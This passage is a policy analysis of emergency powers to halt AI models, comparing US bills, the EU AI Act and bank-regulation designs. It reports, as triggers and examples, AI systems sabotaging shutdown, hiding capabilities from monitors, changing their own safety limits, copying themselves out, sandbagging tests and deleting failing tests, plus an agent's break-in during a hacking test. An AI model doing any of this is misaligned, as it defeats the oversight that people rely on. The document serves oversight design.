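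An automatic stop also depends on a public number, such as a share index, that changes as soon as trouble starts. No comparable number exists for the danger from a general-purpose AI model. Even with a known jailbreak or a high score on a hacking test, officials still have to judge how likely an attack is.

Stopping only the AI traders might be worse than stopping everyone. If AI agents did much of the buying, switching them off during a panic would leave sellers with fewer buyers. The short-selling ban suggests this risk, since restricting one group of traders made the market work worse for the others. Pausing the whole market avoids that problem, but it also stops people who had nothing to do with the fault.

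### Which lending rules carry over

Records, expiry dates, disclosure and audits all suit an emergency halt. The mink case is a good argument for keeping records, because an inquiry with strong legal powers still could not recover the prime minister's messages. Any duty to preserve evidence therefore has to cover officials' phones. Expiry dates work best when they force a new decision, as EPA's 90-day rule does. Disclosure is usually easier for a halt than for a loan, since a deployment halt is visible anyway. An auditor needs similar models that stayed online for comparison, much as Boehmer and colleagues needed shares outside the short-selling ban.

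The Treasury Secretary approves emergency loans partly because they put public money at risk. For an order to stop an AI system, the second official should instead check the evidence of danger and the legal basis for the order. A lawyer with the power to refuse could have limited Denmark's mink cull to infected herds and those nearby. A similar check in June 2026 would at least have made the Commerce Department explain why it counted remote use of a model as an export.

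The approach to equal treatment also has to change. Firms usually want to belong to a class that may borrow. Companies such as General Motors likewise joined the SEC's list during the ban because it protected them. No developer will ask to be included in a halt, so fairness has to come from testing comparable models and explaining any difference in treatment.

Collateral has no real counterpart in an emergency halt, because the overseer lends nothing and the developer has nothing to secure. Requiring a developer to post a deposit before its model could resume operating would only add to its losses. Penalty rates would not work either. They discourage borrowers from asking for help they do not need, but the overseer decides whether to order a halt, so a charge on the developer would discourage the wrong party.

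The power to order a stop cannot depend on the developer's consent, since the overseer needs that power most when the developer refuses. The overseer should still ask for consent, because a developer can withdraw its own model more smoothly by choice than under an order. Boeing, for example, supported the grounding. The overseer should set a short deadline for the answer and record the request, so that a private phone call does not replace the safeguards of a formal order.

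### Deployment halts, training halts and released weights

Developers regularly save copies of an unfinished model during training so that they can recover from hardware failures. A developer ordered to halt training can therefore resume later from the last copy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and saves a copy every hour. An abrupt stop would lose at most an hour of work, worth $200,000. Leaving the chips idle for 18 days would cost another $86.4 million, but the developer could use many of them for other work, such as serving customers.

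Pausing a training run does not damage the model, though the developer loses time against its rivals, and after several months the unfinished model may be out of date. Nobody outside the company has to replace a working system, so an overseer can justify a short training halt on weaker evidence than a deployment halt would need. The overseer should still have some evidence, because officials who can stop a run without disturbing the public may be tempted to do it often.

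A deployment halt is technically easy to reverse when the developer runs the model on its own servers. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the day after Commerce withdrew its controls. The effects on customers are harder to reverse. Some will have missed deadlines or rebuilt their products around a rival model, and a company that lost its main customer during the halt may have closed.

Neither kind of halt works well once a developer has published a model's weights. An overseer can order the developer to remove the files and ask hosting services to do the same, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep using and copying them, and can remove the safeguards. The order then burdens law-abiding users more than attackers, who have the least reason to obey it.

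The timing of the halt therefore matters more for a model with downloadable weights. Suppose an overseer receives a worrying but unconfirmed test result the day before a planned release. A week's halt would set the developer back by a week, while a mistaken decision to let the release go ahead may be irreversible. The same order a day after the release would inconvenience honest users just as much and prevent far less harm. An overseer should accept weaker evidence for a brief halt before release than for one after it, and should use the extra days to repeat the test.

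## What emergency powers over AI exist or have been proposed?

The European Union can already order a general-purpose AI model off its market. The United States has no law written for that purpose, so the Commerce Department relied on export controls in June 2026. Two bills introduced that July, the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, would create such a power, and a third would stop advanced AI development. None had become law by early December 2026.

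### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to keep a working way to shut down their AI systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers only systems that the operating company offers to others, for example as a hosted service, and that earned the company and its affiliates at least $500 million in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

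The revenue test works poorly for new models. Anthropic's Fable 5 was three days old when Commerce restricted it, so it had earned nothing in 2025. If the test applies to each model separately, the bill would not cover any model until at least the January after its release. If it applies to all of a company's expensive systems together, the bill would cover an established developer's new model from the first day but not a start-up's first one. The bill requires Homeland Security to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department could use these updates to fix the problem, but a Secretary who disliked the law could also use them to narrow it.

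### An incident that "has occurred"

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event count, provided they happen outside structured testing, which includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses):

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
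- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

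Only the second requires any harm, so Homeland Security could act on an early sign of trouble. But the fourth has no minimum level of seriousness. Read literally, it would allow an order when a coding assistant deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault, because the assistant has arguably pursued the wrong goal. The main restraint is that the action ordered must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

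In another respect the trigger is too narrow, because a danger that researchers discover in a test does not count, however serious, until the system does something similar in ordinary use. Some supporters describe a broader power. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation praises the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" in a passage about the tools developers should maintain, not in the power to order their use.

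Lieu's office also claims that the bill addresses two recent incidents, but it might not have covered either. In one, the Fable 5 affair, Amazon's researchers apparently found the jailbreak through testing, and nobody has reported that the model escaped anyone's control or caused damage on the required scale.

The other is a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed in July that an autonomous agent built on its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking ability. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The Secretary could reply that the test ended when the agent left its controlled environment, since the bill's definition of red-teaming requires such an environment. It is less clear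 whether the bill covers unreleased models at all. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems offered to third parties. A company that qualifies through its public products might also have to obey orders about its internal models, because the definition of a covered system mentions only the cost of computing. The company would have a good argument against that, however.

The actions listed in the bill are stopping a model from answering requests, ending users' access, suspending particular accounts and shutting the system down. These all halt or limit deployment, and the bill doesn't mention training. An overseer worried about an unfinished model would have to stretch the meaning of "action" to order a halt to its training.

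### From the order to the court

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could block an order. After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied.

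A company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would count as denied. The bill never requires the Secretary to give the company written reasons, so a company that petitioned at the last moment could lose on the seventh day without an explanation. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order if it filed within 60 days, but the court would have no deadline to rule.

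Under the 48-hour limit on petitions, a developer that fixed the flaw in the third week would have no right to ask for reconsideration. The order would have no expiry date and would not need to state what the developer must do to end it, so the Secretary could demand almost anything in return for lifting it. Critics accused the European Central Bank of using this kind of leverage in Cyprus and Greece.

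Homeland Security could, after a hearing, fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the law's ordinary rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer whose model made a hypothetical $50 million a day in profit would lose less by paying the maximum fine than by obeying the order. The Attorney General could also sue for a court order, which would be harder to ignore. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it, so a developer whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency might pay nothing.

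Developers would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. That is slow for a law about emergencies.

The bill requires little review after the fact. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the determination and the action ordered, but has no deadline, whereas the Federal Reserve must report an emergency loan within seven days. Information that a company submits is exempt from federal and state open-records laws. The exemption does not cover the order itself, but nobody has to publish it. Homeland Security must check afterwards that the company obeyed the order, but the bill assigns nobody to check whether the order was justified and provides no compensation if it was not.

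The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and no amendment appears to have followed by early December. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, but that looked unlikely. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that some lawmakers wanted a kill switch but Congress had no clear consensus on what an AI law should contain. If the bill expires, Lieu will have to reintroduce it and could add the missing limits then.

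### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day. Its emergency power is better designed. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could therefore halt training or restrict an unreleased model, and would not have to wait for harm to occur. The power applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, regardless of how much the company earns.

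The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too immediate. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to withdraw it once the company met those conditions or the risk passed. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, and the company could then go to the federal district court in Washington.

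Forty-five days is still a long time for a provisional order. The June halt lasted 18 days, so Commerce could have imposed and lifted it twice within 45 days on a preliminary determination alone.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk strictly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

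The bill does not make clear whether a company could defend itself with the argument Anthropic used in June, that other companies' models could do the same things. Help with making a cyberweapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which suggests that Anthropic could have cited its rivals' models. But a separate exclusion, for information people can find elsewhere, does not apply when the other source is a general-purpose AI model. Congress would have to decide whether to allow the defence. Allowing it could let companies with equally dangerous models each cite the others, while rejecting it would let the Secretary stop one company for selling what its competitors also sell.

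The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, which would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give the Secretary a source of warnings other than the developer and its competitors. But the developer would choose and pay the verifier, which could make the verifier reluctant to report a risk. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether these organisations were independent of the industry, but not on the emergency orders.

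Obernolte and Trahan also tried to prevent another improvised order. Their bill would bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under the bill itself. Officials could still restrict a model on other grounds, as Lutnick did in June when he cited foreign military intelligence.

The bill may change substantially. Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later. The original would have barred states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic risk, while the new version would override only weaker state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

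### The EU's power over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although the Act calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

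Providers have the procedural rights that EU law gives makers of ordinary products. Before taking a measure, the Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act at once, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. Officials may also begin with a "structured dialogue", and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by formal decision. Anthropic's promises to Commerce in June had no comparable legal form.

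The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission could not use this power to halt a training run. It also sets no expiry date. A provider could challenge a measure in the EU's courts, but the Cypriot depositors' cases took years.

The table compares the three powers that an official could use against a particular model.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill, as introduced) | EU AI Act (in force) |
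|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Decider | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | European Commission |
| Consent | None, but must consult two officials | None | None |
| Scope | Large developers' finished systems; unreleased models unclear | Development, deployment and internal use | Models on the EU market |
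| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | None |
| Appeal | Petition within 48 hours, then the D.C. Circuit | Expedited hearing, then federal courts | Ten working days to respond unless urgent, then EU courts |
| Disclosure | Report to Congress with no deadline | Every order goes to Congress, with reports twice a year | Exact grounds go to the provider |
| Audit | Of the company's compliance only | None of the orders | None specific to these measures |

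None of the three requires joint consent. An American Secretary could act alone under either bill, as Lutnick did, although the FRONTIER Act would at least make the Secretary defend the decision at a hearing.

### Reviews before release and a general pause

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June 2026, ten days before Commerce acted against Anthropic. The order gives nobody the power to halt a model, and it expressly rules out compulsory licensing or approval of new models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes it as directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework, under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government has not published the resulting framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test for or what happens after a bad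 result. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that his bureau had tools for developers who ignored the voluntary arrangement, which makes it sound less voluntary.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make such reviews compulsory. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to examine a model before release, with a possible extension of 30 days. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the government's silence counts against the developer. The difference makes some sense, because an unreleased model has no customers to cut off and no incident has yet occurred. But if the agency was too short of staff to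 finish a review on time, the developer could release a dangerous model.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose a much broader stop. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Developers of advanced AI would have to suspend that work until regulators set safety requirements. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Companies that violated the law could be broken up, and executives could face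 decades in prison, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

This is ordinary legislation, not an emergency power, because Congress would order the stop and no official would have to judge a particular model. That removes the suspicion of favouritism that followed the order against Anthropic. It also means a developer could not end the pause by proving its own model safe. The pause would last until the new department wrote its rules, and a president who opposed the department or favoured the pause could delay those rules for a very long time.

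Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January, when Democrats will control both houses. They will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need. The Associated Press notes that Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, so he might veto the bill if it passed.

### Britain and China

Britain has no emergency power written for AI. Ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows temporary regulations when an event threatens serious damage to people's welfare, the environment or national security and existing law may not be enough. The regulations can prohibit particular activities. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Unlike the letters of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the Act gives ministers legal authority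 before they act, but they must still seek Parliament's approval within days. The Act is meant for national emergencies, however, and a court might doubt that one faulty AI model qualified as one.

Chinese regulators can order a company to suspend a public generative AI service if it seriously breaks the rules or refuses to correct a violation. Under China's Cybersecurity Law, the State Council, the country's cabinet, can also approve temporary restrictions on network communications in particular areas during a major security incident. Suspension is a penalty and the Cybersecurity Law power is aimed at networks, so officials would have to improvise to use either against a dangerous model that had broken no rule.

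### Objections to a required off switch

A mechanism that can stop a widely used AI system in minutes is an attractive target for attackers. An intruder who controlled it could cut off thousands of businesses, and a convincing forged order might do the same. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this risk because it would not create a single switch. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that each company would carry out orders on its own system and that Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers. An attacker would therefore have to break into each developer separately.

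That is less reassuring for the customers of one very large developer. Much of this risk exists without the bill, because companies can already switch off the models they host, as Anthropic did within hours in June. But the bill does not require a developer to protect the shutdown mechanism or to check that an order is genuine. Homeland Security would have to publish voluntary standards for shutdowns within 180 days, which could cover both. Requiring two employees to approve a shutdown, after one of them calls the department back on a known number, would be a very small burden.

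The AI system might attack the switch. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supports the bill partly because models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. This is a good reason to require a switch, but it also means the switch must run on equipment the model cannot reach. Even then, the switch could not stop a copy on someone else's computers.

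The other main objection is that a shutdown can disable services that depend on the model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, another supporter, compares the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast, and argues that developers who can stop their systems will win customers in riskier markets. They may, but a hospital might be less willing to buy from a supplier that the government can order to stop overnight.

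The sponsors offer a more practical answer in the bill itself. When Homeland Security writes the rules on shutdown tools, it must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary does not have to consider any of this when issuing an order. The order must be proportionate to the incident, but the bill does not mention weighing the harm to users, an omission that one added phrase could fix.

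Moving customers to an earlier version will not always work either. The older model may share the flaw, as Anthropic's tests suggested in June. Software built around the newer model may also behave differently with the older one, and a business that has never tested the switch would discover any problems during the emergency.

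## How could a power to stop AI systems be both fast and answerable?

The bills before Congress lack some checks on an emergency halt, such as an expiry date or an audit. Researchers have published broader designs for overseeing AI companies, two of which borrow from bank supervision. Both would help an overseer learn of a danger early, but they would do less to control how the overseer responds.

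### Two designs borrowed from bank regulation

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a warning and response system that would cover models companies use internally, for example as research assistants. In the first of its two parts, company testers, outside researchers and government laboratories would report dangerous abilities, thefts and signs of lost control to a government office. The office would pass each report to a group of specialists who had already agreed on their first steps, such as cutting a model off from its network.

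The second part sets controls by three scores. "Effective compute-at-risk" estimates how much harm a model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two fractions between 0 and 1, one for how freely the model can act and one for how many people and systems it can reach. The second score counts hours of testing, with less weight for testers who work for the developer or have limited access. The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta works through an invented model:

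| Score | Invented model | Level that brings stricter controls |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute-at-risk | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ or more |
| Weighted testing hours | 588 | Below 1,000 |
| Safe behaviour under pressure | 0.62 | Below 0.75 |

The model took 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Multiplying that by Mehta's best estimates of the two fractions, 0.70 and 0.15, gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. But the company disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the overseer uses the highest plausible values, 0.85 and 0.25, which put the model above the threshold. A company that hides information therefore faces stricter controls. The testing score works in a similar way. Testers spent 1,680 hours on the model, but the 1,200 hours worked by the developer's own staff count as only 360.

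The model in the example stays on, but the company must isolate it from most of the network, stop it from changing production software until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. In an emergency, an overseer could likewise switch off one dangerous function and leave the rest running.

Mehta would let courts review decisions to escalate and require legislators to renew the whole system periodically. Renewing the system would not end a control on a particular model, so each order would need its own expiry date. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot. Mehta suggests that the Commerce Department's export bureau (BIS) and testing body (CAISI) host it, but neither can currently compel companies to report incidents. The pilot would not cover released products like Fable 5.

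Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banks fails in two ways. Nobody can audit a model's abilities as they would a balance sheet, and the scores are estimates that companies will try to game. Also, a central bank can still lend when a bank's safeguards fail, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous model that has spread, so early action is more valuable for AI than for banking.

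The other design, continuous supervision, relies more on people than on scores. Officials follow a few important companies all year, read internal documents, question staff and ask for more information whenever something looks wrong. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Peter Wills, who argued in a 2025 paper for supervising AI developers, suggests that supervisors could prohibit, delay, modify or undo a model's deployment.

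Here an official's judgment triggers the stop, so a supervisor could respond to a danger that no score was designed to detect. The supervisory team would also know which engineer to call and which logs to read on the day of an alarm. But supervisors who spend years with a company may come to share its outlook or hope to work there. Bank regulators try to prevent this by rotating staff, making them wait before they join a company they supervised, and having outsiders review their work. These measures mostly address leniency and do less about a supervisor who is too harsh, because much of the work is confidential and few outsiders would find out.

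Early information helps little if nobody has decided who will act on it. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how organisations would respond together when prevention fails. Mengesha wants organisations to share their "if-then" plans with one another in advance, including how they would decide what to do about a warning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) similarly argues that measures planned in advance and graded by danger would fit the Chinese government's existing approach to emergencies.

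### Can officials act first and seek approval later?

However good the plans, an emergency may arise that the law does not cover. Legal theorists disagree about what officials should do then.

Gross (2003) argues in *Chaos and Rules* that officials may sometimes have to break the law, provided they admit it openly and let the public judge them afterwards. The public, usually through its representatives, can approve what they did, for example by passing a law that protects them from lawsuits. If it refuses, they may lose their jobs or face prosecution. Because officials cannot know beforehand how the public will respond, they have a reason to break the law only when they believe the danger is extreme.

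Gross prefers this to writing broad emergency powers into law, because such powers tend to outlast the emergency and spread. In 1988, for example, the British government restricted suspects' right to silence in Northern Ireland, citing mainly terrorism. Six years later, Parliament adopted nearly the same rules for ordinary suspects in England and Wales.

The Bank of England's breach of its note limit in 1857 came close to what Gross describes, since ministers told Parliament about it and asked for an indemnity. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did not come close, because Howard Lutnick claimed that export law already gave him the power to issue it, so Congress never had to decide whether to approve an unlawful act.

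Gross's approach suits lending better than halting AI systems. In 1857 the Bank was willing to issue the extra notes, so ministers needed only to reassure it. A halt needs the cooperation of a developer, which may not want to stop and has no legal duty to obey an order that the overseer admits is unlawful. The overseer therefore needs a statute in place before the emergency.

Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, doubt that such a statute would restrain the government much. They compare the responses to the terrorist attacks of 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008, and draw on Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who argued that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis. Legislators have little reason to spend time on a crisis while it is still a distant problem, and they cannot move fast enough to manage it once it begins. Officials therefore stretch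 old laws, as the Federal Reserve did in 2008 with a provision from 1932, and then ask Congress for more power. Courts mostly get involved after officials have made the main decisions.

The June order fits this account well. Commerce used a 2018 export law for a purpose Congress had probably not considered, and the only known lawsuit ended without a ruling.

Posner and Vermeule's own evidence also shows that Congress can set limits even in a panic. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy troubled assets, with no review by courts. Congress provided the money but released it in stages and added oversight. Posner and Vermeule think the President still got most of what he wanted, and they question how well the oversight worked.

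Their argument is strongest against limits that Congress must later choose to enforce. They cite the laws passed after the Watergate scandal of the 1970s, which restrained presidents little once public anger had faded. But an expiry date takes effect without anyone having to act. The SEC's ban on short selling ended within its 30-day limit, and in 2020 the Treasury Secretary used a statutory date to close lending facilities that the Federal Reserve wanted to keep open. A law on halting AI systems should rely on expiry dates wherever possible.

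Criddle (2010) writes in *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* that few legal scholars have embraced Schmitt's theory as enthusiastically as Vermeule. Philip Wallach, who wrote a book on the legality of the 2008 rescues, takes a middle view. He accepts that officials assembled their powers from whatever laws they could find and "often sought legitimacy as an afterthought", but, according to The New Rambler's *Review of To the Edge*, he replies that no all-powerful leader emerged from the crisis. In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Wallach complains that officials persistently failed to set out clear principles for their response, though he finds this understandable in the rush to save Bear Stearns. An AI overseer would have less excuse for such a failure if it had published its thresholds beforehand.

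### When should unelected officials hold the power?

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, worries about how much power unelected officials hold, a theme of Tucker (2023), in *Solving the Democratic Deficit in Central Banks and Other Independent Agencies*. In an earlier chapter, Tucker (2016), in *How Can Central Banks Deliver Credible Commitment and Be “Emergency Institutions”?*, he sets four conditions for giving a task to an independent agency. An emergency halt meets some of them better than others:

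- **Society has settled what it wants.** Nearly everyone wants to prevent an attack on a water supply. People disagree much more about whether to slow AI development in general.
- **Legislators can state the goal reasonably clearly.** "Prevent imminent mass harm from a model" is fairly clear. "Keep AI safe" is not.
- **Independence makes a promise more believable.** Politicians may promise to stop a dangerous product and then hesitate because millions of voters use it or its maker is a large donor.
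- **The agency need not make major choices about who wins and who loses.** A five-day halt costs a developer money, but a halt of several months could hand its market to a rival.

An independent overseer could therefore reasonably order a short halt of one model. Elected officials should decide whether to order a long halt, or one that covers much of the industry.

Tucker also wants the law to specify what happens when an agency reaches the limit of its powers but could do more to contain a crisis. He would not let unelected officials exceed those powers on their own authority, even if the legislature is paralysed, and says the elected executive must take responsibility. He admits that he is "stuck" on a harder case, in which a president privately wants the agency to act but would do harm by approving it openly. He advises leaving as few situations as possible without either a plan or a named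 person to decide. If a law covered only hosted models, for example, it should state who may act when the danger comes from a training run.

### How much evidence should a short order need?

An overseer can act on weaker evidence if the order is short. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt costs $20 million a day and a real danger would cause $10 billion of damage. A five-day halt costs $100 million, which is 1 per cent of $10 billion, so it is worth ordering if the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. An 18-day halt costs $360 million, so the chance must be above 3.6 per cent.

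The calculation leaves out harm to users and assumes that the halt prevents all the damage. The table shows how the thresholds change if either assumption is wrong.

| Assumption (invented figures) | Five-day order is worth making above | 18-day order is worth making above |
|---|---|---|
| A halt costs $20 million a day and prevents all the damage | 1% | 3.6% |
| Users lose another $30 million a day | 2.5% | 9% |
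| The halt prevents only half the damage, and users lose nothing | 2% | 7.2% |

The overseer can also use a short order to find out more. Suppose the chance of danger is 2 per cent, users lose nothing, five days of tests will show for certain whether the danger is real, and a real flaw takes another 13 days to fix. Ordering all 18 days at once costs $360 million to avoid an expected loss of $200 million. A five-day order, renewed only if the tests confirm the danger, gives the same protection for less than a third of the cost. It costs $100 million plus a 2 per cent chance of another $260 million, or about $105 million on average.

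Real tests are less reliable, and repeated renewals can defeat the purpose of a short order. Suppose the chance of harm is 1.5 per cent and the first five days settle nothing. Another five days looks worthwhile because it would cost $100 million, less than the expected damage of $150 million. But the two orders together cost $200 million, which is more than the expected damage. Each order looks sensible only because the overseer assumes that its five days will settle the question. To renew an order, the overseer should have to show either that the evidence of danger is now stronger or that specific work in the next period is likely to settle the question.

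The figures will also be guesses, and overestimating the damage tenfold makes the threshold ten times too low. Officials should write down their estimates so that an auditor can see whether they were reasonable, but should not treat the result as precise.

### One case, hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, a law lets the overseer halt a model for five days if a second official agrees.

At 9 am on Monday, a university laboratory reports that a widely used model took control of a simulated water plant during a test. The overseer logs the report and the laboratory's commercial interests, and its supervisors check the developer's records for similar requests from real users. Existing supervision matters most at this stage, because officials starting from nothing might need days to find the right records. Supervision fails if the developer has hidden the records or an official ignores the report.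 The overseer should therefore be unable to edit the log.

At 3 pm on Monday, after the developer has refused a written request to act voluntarily, the overseer orders it to switch off the model's ability to operate other computers. The model can still answer questions, but if the developer cannot separate the two functions within two hours, the whole model must go offline. Joint consent is the main check on the order, so the second official must read the evidence and not just the overseer's summary. That official might still sign in a hurry. If the official cannot be reached, the overseer could act alone for 24 hours, after which the order would lapse without the second signature. The order might also be too narrow, since the model could still write an attack for a person to carry out.

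At 3 pm on Tuesday, the developer receives written reasons for the order, including the evidence, the estimate of the danger and the legal basis. Writing them can expose a weak case, including to the officials themselves. Officials could evade this requirement with a vague phrase such as "unacceptable risk", so a judge should be able to lift an order whose reasons contain no facts about the model. The overseer has until Thursday to add a condition for ending the halt.

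Between Tuesday and Thursday, a laboratory that neither raised the alarm nor advised on the order repeats the attack. The attack succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts on this model and in none of 20 on each of two rivals, which gives the overseer a reason to restrict only one company. An independent repeat is the best check on a mistaken alarm, but even if every attempt had failed, that would not have proved the model safe. Mehta cites research showing that some advanced models can deliberately perform badly on tests they recognise. The laboratory should therefore also examine records of the model's ordinary use.

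On Friday, while the halt is still in force, a judge holds a hearing on whether the evidence justified the order on Monday and whether it still does. The overseer has to prove its case, and the developer and affected users can challenge it. The judge may not understand the tests and may defer to the officials. An independent technical adviser would help, but four days is little time to prepare.

The order expires on Saturday at 3 pm unless both officials sign again and cite new evidence. They renew it until the second laboratory can no longer make the attack or close variants of it work, for up to 13 days. The developer fixes the flaw in nine days, and the overseer has 48 hours to confirm the repair or name what is still missing. Because the order expires, the officials must justify extending it even if nobody complains. But it could also expire while the model is still dangerous if the second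 official is slow, so the overseer should request renewal by Friday morning.

Over the next six months, auditors judge the order from the file that officials locked on Monday, and test the preserved model separately. The public has known about the order since the first day, and more of the record is published in stages. If the order was unlawful, the developer can claim compensation. The audit comes too late to help the developer during the halt, and officials may have left embarrassing emails out of the file. Its main value is to make officials more careful next time.

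If the developer had needed more than 18 days, the decision should have passed to elected officials, for example through a vote under Ackerman's rule of rising majorities. This follows from Tucker's argument that elected officials should decide on large gains and losses.

### Three ways the design could fail

An overseer might never act, because nearly every check in the timetable makes a halt harder to order, and an official who fears a hostile hearing can avoid one by doing nothing. Aviation regulators, for example, let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash.

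A power to stop AI systems could borrow part of Mehta's design, in which a public index would show when AI abilities were advancing unusually fast and the government office would have to respond publicly, though it could still decide against stricter controls. If a laboratory confirmed that a model had crossed a published danger threshold, the overseer could similarly have 24 hours to order a halt or send senior legislators its reasons for refusing. Auditors would examine refusals as well as halts.

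A stronger rule would automatically stop the model for one day unless the overseer objected. On the invented figures, a one-day stop costs $20 million and is worth it if the chance of danger is above 0.2 per cent, provided a day is enough to settle whether the danger is real. But the laboratory would then effectively be able to stop the model, which would give rivals a reason to influence it. Requiring two laboratories to agree would reduce that risk, though no rule can ensure that a timid official judges the evidence well.

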